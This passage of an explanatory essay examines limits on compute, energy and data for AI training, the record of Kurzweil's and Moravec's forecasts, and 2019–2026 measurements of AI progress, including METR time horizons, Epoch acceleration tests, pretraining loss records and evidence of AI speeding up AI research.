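Spending is the largest contributor and has the clearest limit. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $98 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten, around 8 percent of present world output. Run length is also limited. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that a run of more than 14 or 15 months is unlikely to be worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first.

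Electricity may become scarce before money does. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for three-quarters of the increase. It names slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main constraints. Epoch AI has found that the power needed for the largest training runs doubles about every year. At that rate, if the largest run drew one gigawatt in 2026, the largest in 2030 would draw 16. Over a full year, that would be 140 terawatt-hours, about a seventh of the agency's projection for all data centres. Such a run is conceivable, but the trend could not continue for many years after it.

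Text is also finite, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust the supply of high-quality human writing later this decade. Models can generate new training material, and programs can learn from simulations or from attempts at tasks with checkable answers. But training on unfiltered model output can make the next model worse, and it is unclear how much the better methods will help. If efficiency gains have come mainly from data, this limit matters more than another generation of chips.

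### Why exponential inputs need not give exponential ability

Even if every input keeps growing, ability might not grow at the same rate. On Kaplan's curve, for example, the loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation lowers it by only 11 percent. Halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computation, which is more than nine years of growth at 4.4-fold a year. The curve describes one way of training, and a better method can shift it. It also doesn't show how much a small reduction in loss improves ability, and the last few percent may include the difference between a plausible proof and a correct one.

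Chess gives the same result on a scale that people understand, since steady gains in Elo rating required exponential growth in search. By Moravec's account, chess computers rose from a rating of 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. That is about 270 points for each tenfold increase, even if the whole gain is credited to search and none to the better ideas that also helped. The Elo scale is itself logarithmic, and a player with a 270-point advantage scores about 83 percent against the weaker one.

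Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in compute produces exponential progress in ability. If each equal step in ability needs several times as much effective compute as the last, tenfold yearly growth in compute produces only linear progress. Progress is exponential if ability rises in proportion to compute. They add that brute force fails on most hard problems, and that advances usually come from searching more cleverly.

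They also point out that linear progress at the frontier could still transform the economy, because whatever machines can do today becomes cheaper. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion now will cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. A company could then run a million copies of a system for about what one costs today. Whether a million copies amount to a greater intelligence depends on how well they can divide the work, and there is little evidence on that yet.

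### The forecasters' record

Kurzweil has made enough predictions for specific years that their accuracy can be scored. In 2010 he reviewed 147 that he had made for 2009 and counted 86 percent as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They rated about 42 percent true or weakly true, according to results published on LessWrong in 2013. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with roughly a hundred predictions for 2019, and the volunteers found more than half of them plainly false. The difference between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' shows how much the result depends on the judge, but differences between judges do not easily explain why the twenty-year forecasts did worse than the ten-year ones.

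Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 dollars would match the human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This prediction is a direct test of his method. In 2026, the same sum adjusted for inflation buys between a fiftieth and a third of that speed, depending on the precision of the calculations.

Moravec's hardware forecast did better, partly by luck. He later recalled that his estimate of the brain's computing power had risen from 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s to 10^14 in the 1990s. Between his two books, he raised the computing power needed to match the brain tenfold and lowered the price of the computer that would supply it from $10,000 to $1,000. His date stayed at about 2030 because computing costs had begun to fall faster. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that machines would rival human intelligence in 2050, about 20 years after the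 hardware was available.

Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would match human abilities. He pictured those abilities as a landscape in which computers rise like floodwater, covering arithmetic first, then chess and theorem proving, and finally movement, hand-eye coordination and social life. Mathematics did come well before housework, but conversation came much earlier than he expected, probably because the internet holds trillions of words of text and very few records of what hands feel.

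The best-known predicted dates have not yet passed. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, repeated his 1993 range of 2005 to 2030. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions Kurzweil's $10,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass for human before 2030. The bet requires two-hour interviews with each candidate. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was the human in 73 percent of five-minute tests, so Kurzweil looks much more likely to win than he did when he made the bet in 2002.

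Recent forecasts have mostly made the opposite error from his and underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, from October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reports that he had predicted a score of 32 percent on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September. However, 18 months is a short period, and any period of fast progress will make forecasters who expected it look good.

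If a prediction of human-level AI gets the date right, that is only weak evidence for the reasoning behind it. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Because so many people have chosen similar intervals for so long, some of them will be right whatever their arguments.

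Two intermediate steps in Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029 have already proved wrong. Computing per dollar fell well behind his curve, and brain scanning did not supply the software. Two changes made up for these errors. Learning from data replaced the study of the brain, and companies spent vastly more on each machine, which a chart of calculations per $1,000 cannot show. The computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.4-fold a year, enough to make up a shortfall of 25 to 400 times in two to four years. If human-level AI arrives on his date, bigger budgets will have contributed more than cheaper computing. If budgets stop growing before then, training computation would grow by a factor of only about 1.8 a year, and by 1.5 once training runs could get no longer.

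## Measured AI progress from 2019 to 2026

Growth in the inputs to AI, such as computing power, money and data, doesn't show how fast AI itself improves. Researchers can now measure that more directly because they have run successive models since 2019 on the same tests. If machines have begun to improve machines, as the last step of Kurzweil's argument requires, progress on these tests should be speeding up.

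### Tasks measured in human hours

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
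2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time, h the time horizon and b the steepness. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, partly because it would need a great many tasks that short.

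The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, not how long the AI system works on it. AI systems usually finish several times faster. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would finish the work covered by a two-hour horizon in less than two hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

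### From seven months to about four

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR's revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, expanded the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the doubling times before and after the revision. The first row uses the old estimates for the three oldest models.

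| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×17 |

With either set of tasks, later starting dates give shorter doubling times, as one would expect if progress had sped up. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35 and 57 percent shorter than on the old ones, while GPT-5's was 55 percent longer, which made the trend line steeper. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, so METR estimated how long the other 26 would take.

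Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with uncertain times in place of exact ones. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that stretches every human time by the same factor lengthens every horizon without changing the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

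Forecasts based on the seven-month trend soon looked too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. The seven-month trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

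The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model solves nearly every task in the test, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond the data. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but at $150 an hour one human attempt at a 40-hour task costs $6,000, and each task needs several attempts because some people fail.

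METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking during 2026.

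Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

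### The S-curve forecast

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a paper from February 2026, fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point, where growth is fastest, had already passed. In a second model, basic abilities and reasoning improve at separate rates, and overall growth also slows before long. Its stated purpose was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

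The first fit can still be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's longest measured horizon at the time was between five and seven hours, so if the curve describes the horizon itself, it must level off below about 14 hours. A working week of about 40 hours is far above that limit, and a miss that large is hard to attribute to noise, even though individual horizons are uncertain.

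METR had rejected logistic fits because it saw no slowdown and because early data are a poor guide to an S-curve's ceiling, as Sandberg and his colleagues found. The same limitation means that METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling just above the level of the latest models.

### One step in the slope

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a stricter test for acceleration that uses four measures: Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; the logarithm of METR's time horizon; an index of mathematics tests; and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

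For the last two, Epoch estimated each model's ability from individual questions with a formula that is also common in school testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7. So a straight line on this scale means the odds improve exponentially, as with Elo ratings in chess.

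Epoch then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it implies about the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Changes once, with a possible jump |
| Line with at most one bend | Constant, or changes once at a date the data choose |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by an equal amount each year |
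| Power law | Rises at a pace the data set |
| Exponential | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

Epoch fitted the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, scored the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated. This penalizes a flexible curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly.

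Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Reasoning models started higher than earlier models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine an exact growth rate.

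WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its results best. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Their agreement is therefore not strong evidence of acceleration in other kinds of work.

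Growth that speeds up once has very different long-term results from growth that keeps speeding up. Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon has just fallen from seven months to three and a half. If it stays there, the horizon grows by a factor of about 13,000 in the next four years. If the rate of doubling instead doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 860 million. But after six months the two forecasts differ by only 12 percent, far less than the uncertainty in any measured horizon.

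The cause of the change is therefore more informative than the fitted curve. A new training method can raise the rate of progress once, as electronic computers did in the 1940s when they sped up the fall in the cost of computing. Continuing acceleration needs a cause that grows with AI's abilities, such as AI that does AI research.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's internal code that the models had not seen. To compute this loss, developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90 percent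 has a loss of 0.11.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined lines to the loss record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. For a passage of 100 tokens, a year of progress at the old rate makes the correct text about nine times as probable under the model, and a year at the new rate makes it about six million times as probable. On Kaplan's curve, steady growth in computation lowers the loss by a constant percentage each year, so the yearly fall should gradually shrink rather than grow.

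The figure of 7.1 for the size of the break is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that the test set is small. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the earlier period and made the later break look sharper.

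A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Consistent with this explanation, Mowshowitz reads the data as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

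If the backlog is spread over the whole record, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, a third of the recent rate. The curve should flatten again once a backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep it steep or make it steeper. OpenAI's data cover less than a year after the break, too short a time to tell which explanation is right.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had measured the original scaling curve at OpenAI, published Anthropic's loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. This suggests that OpenAI's break is sharp in good part because its progress had stalled earlier. But a backlog at OpenAI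 can't explain a faster fall at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may be real. The companies used different texts, and their numbers are not directly comparable.

### Why the measures disagree

The trend in OpenAI's loss changes slope in early 2026, but the trends in Epoch's index and METR's capability index do not. Three METR researchers offered a possible reason in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output, for instance to work through a problem at length. Benchmark scores depend on both abilities, while loss measures only the first.

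Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is about as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch's scale. Kaplan (2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that produced much of the gain.

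The amounts that reasoning training and better pretraining each contribute could therefore change without affecting total progress. Suppose reasoning training adds 14 points to an index in one year and better pretraining adds 2, and the next year each adds 8. The index rises by 16 points both times, but the loss curve shows a sharp break. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its full reports.

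Loss can also be a poor measure of ability for trivial reasons. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens. Even without such distortions, a loss curve doesn't show which abilities appear at which level of loss. The capability indices are more relevant to the question of acceleration, and they show one clear step in 2024 but no second one in 2026.

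### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can only partly check the conclusion.

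*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from more computing power, which AI research doesn't directly increase. If computing power and better methods each supplied half of the original pace, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. The easier ideas also run out, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

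Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close to her figure. But the agreement depends on her assumption about experiments. If progress in methods grew with labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling that progress would take less than five times the labour. People are also unreliable judges of their own productivity. In an earlier note, METR listed self-reported gains of about two and four times from two surveys, both with strong cautions. It also noted that counts of lines of code are hard to translate into research progress.

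The same note describes an experiment in which AI systems worked alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They started from a record of 85.56 seconds. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour to cut the time by another 1 percent. It then let AI systems spend more than $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and asked what budget people would have needed for the same improvement.

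The answer was between $0 and $3,000, so the best systems gained little more than 1 percent before people became the better investment. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them, while those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real but modest. These results don't contradict the Anthropic assessment, because people and AI working together may achieve far more than AI alone, and Anthropic has stronger models than it had then. But they are a reason not to treat a large speed-up of researchers as proof that AI can replace them.

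Anthropic's acceleration may also have come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) later compared the companies' separate records on Epoch's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount. If later adoption explains Anthropic's speedup, the speedup is weak evidence that AI is doing research. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that Anthropic's data also fit one jump with its Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

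METR saw evidence that these critics could not, so its attribution deserves more weight than a curve fitted by outsiders. The attribution still doesn't establish an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to take over all AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't prevent all acceleration, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

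Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, had taken the sceptical side in September in his essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The question was fair at the time, since the public capability measures showed no new acceleration since 2024. The Anthropic assessment came six weeks later and is the best available answer. However, one company progressing twice as fast as before, for reasons that remain partly secret, is a much weaker result than the explosion Naam doubts. If the speed-up comes from AI, it should grow as the models improve, and the indices for 2027 should bend upwards again.

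### What "superhuman" means for an uneven machine

In early December 2026, according to Techkoll, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture concerns which four-dimensional shapes count as spheres, and mathematicians had failed to settle it for decades. Two weeks earlier, METR's staff had found none of the models' test designs useful.

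A computer can easily check a proof even when the proof is extremely hard to find, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every success. There is no similarly quick way to check the design of a test or the choice of a research direction. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's tasks, which are easier to check, Newsroom America reports. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, so no single number of hours describes what a model can do.

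By Good's definition, which covers every kind of intellectual work, no present system is superhuman. If "superhuman" means better than any person at some tasks, chess computers have qualified since the 1990s, and today's models qualify in parts of mathematics. Neither definition matches the point at which machines could take over their own improvement. For that, they would have to do every necessary part of AI research, including choosing what to investigate, but they would not have to outdo people at unrelated work such as writing novels.

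Jones's argument about weak links applies here, because any part of research that still needs people would limit the pace of the whole. Judging ideas and results well seems to be one of those parts. The ratings for test design suggest that models are improving at this, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.
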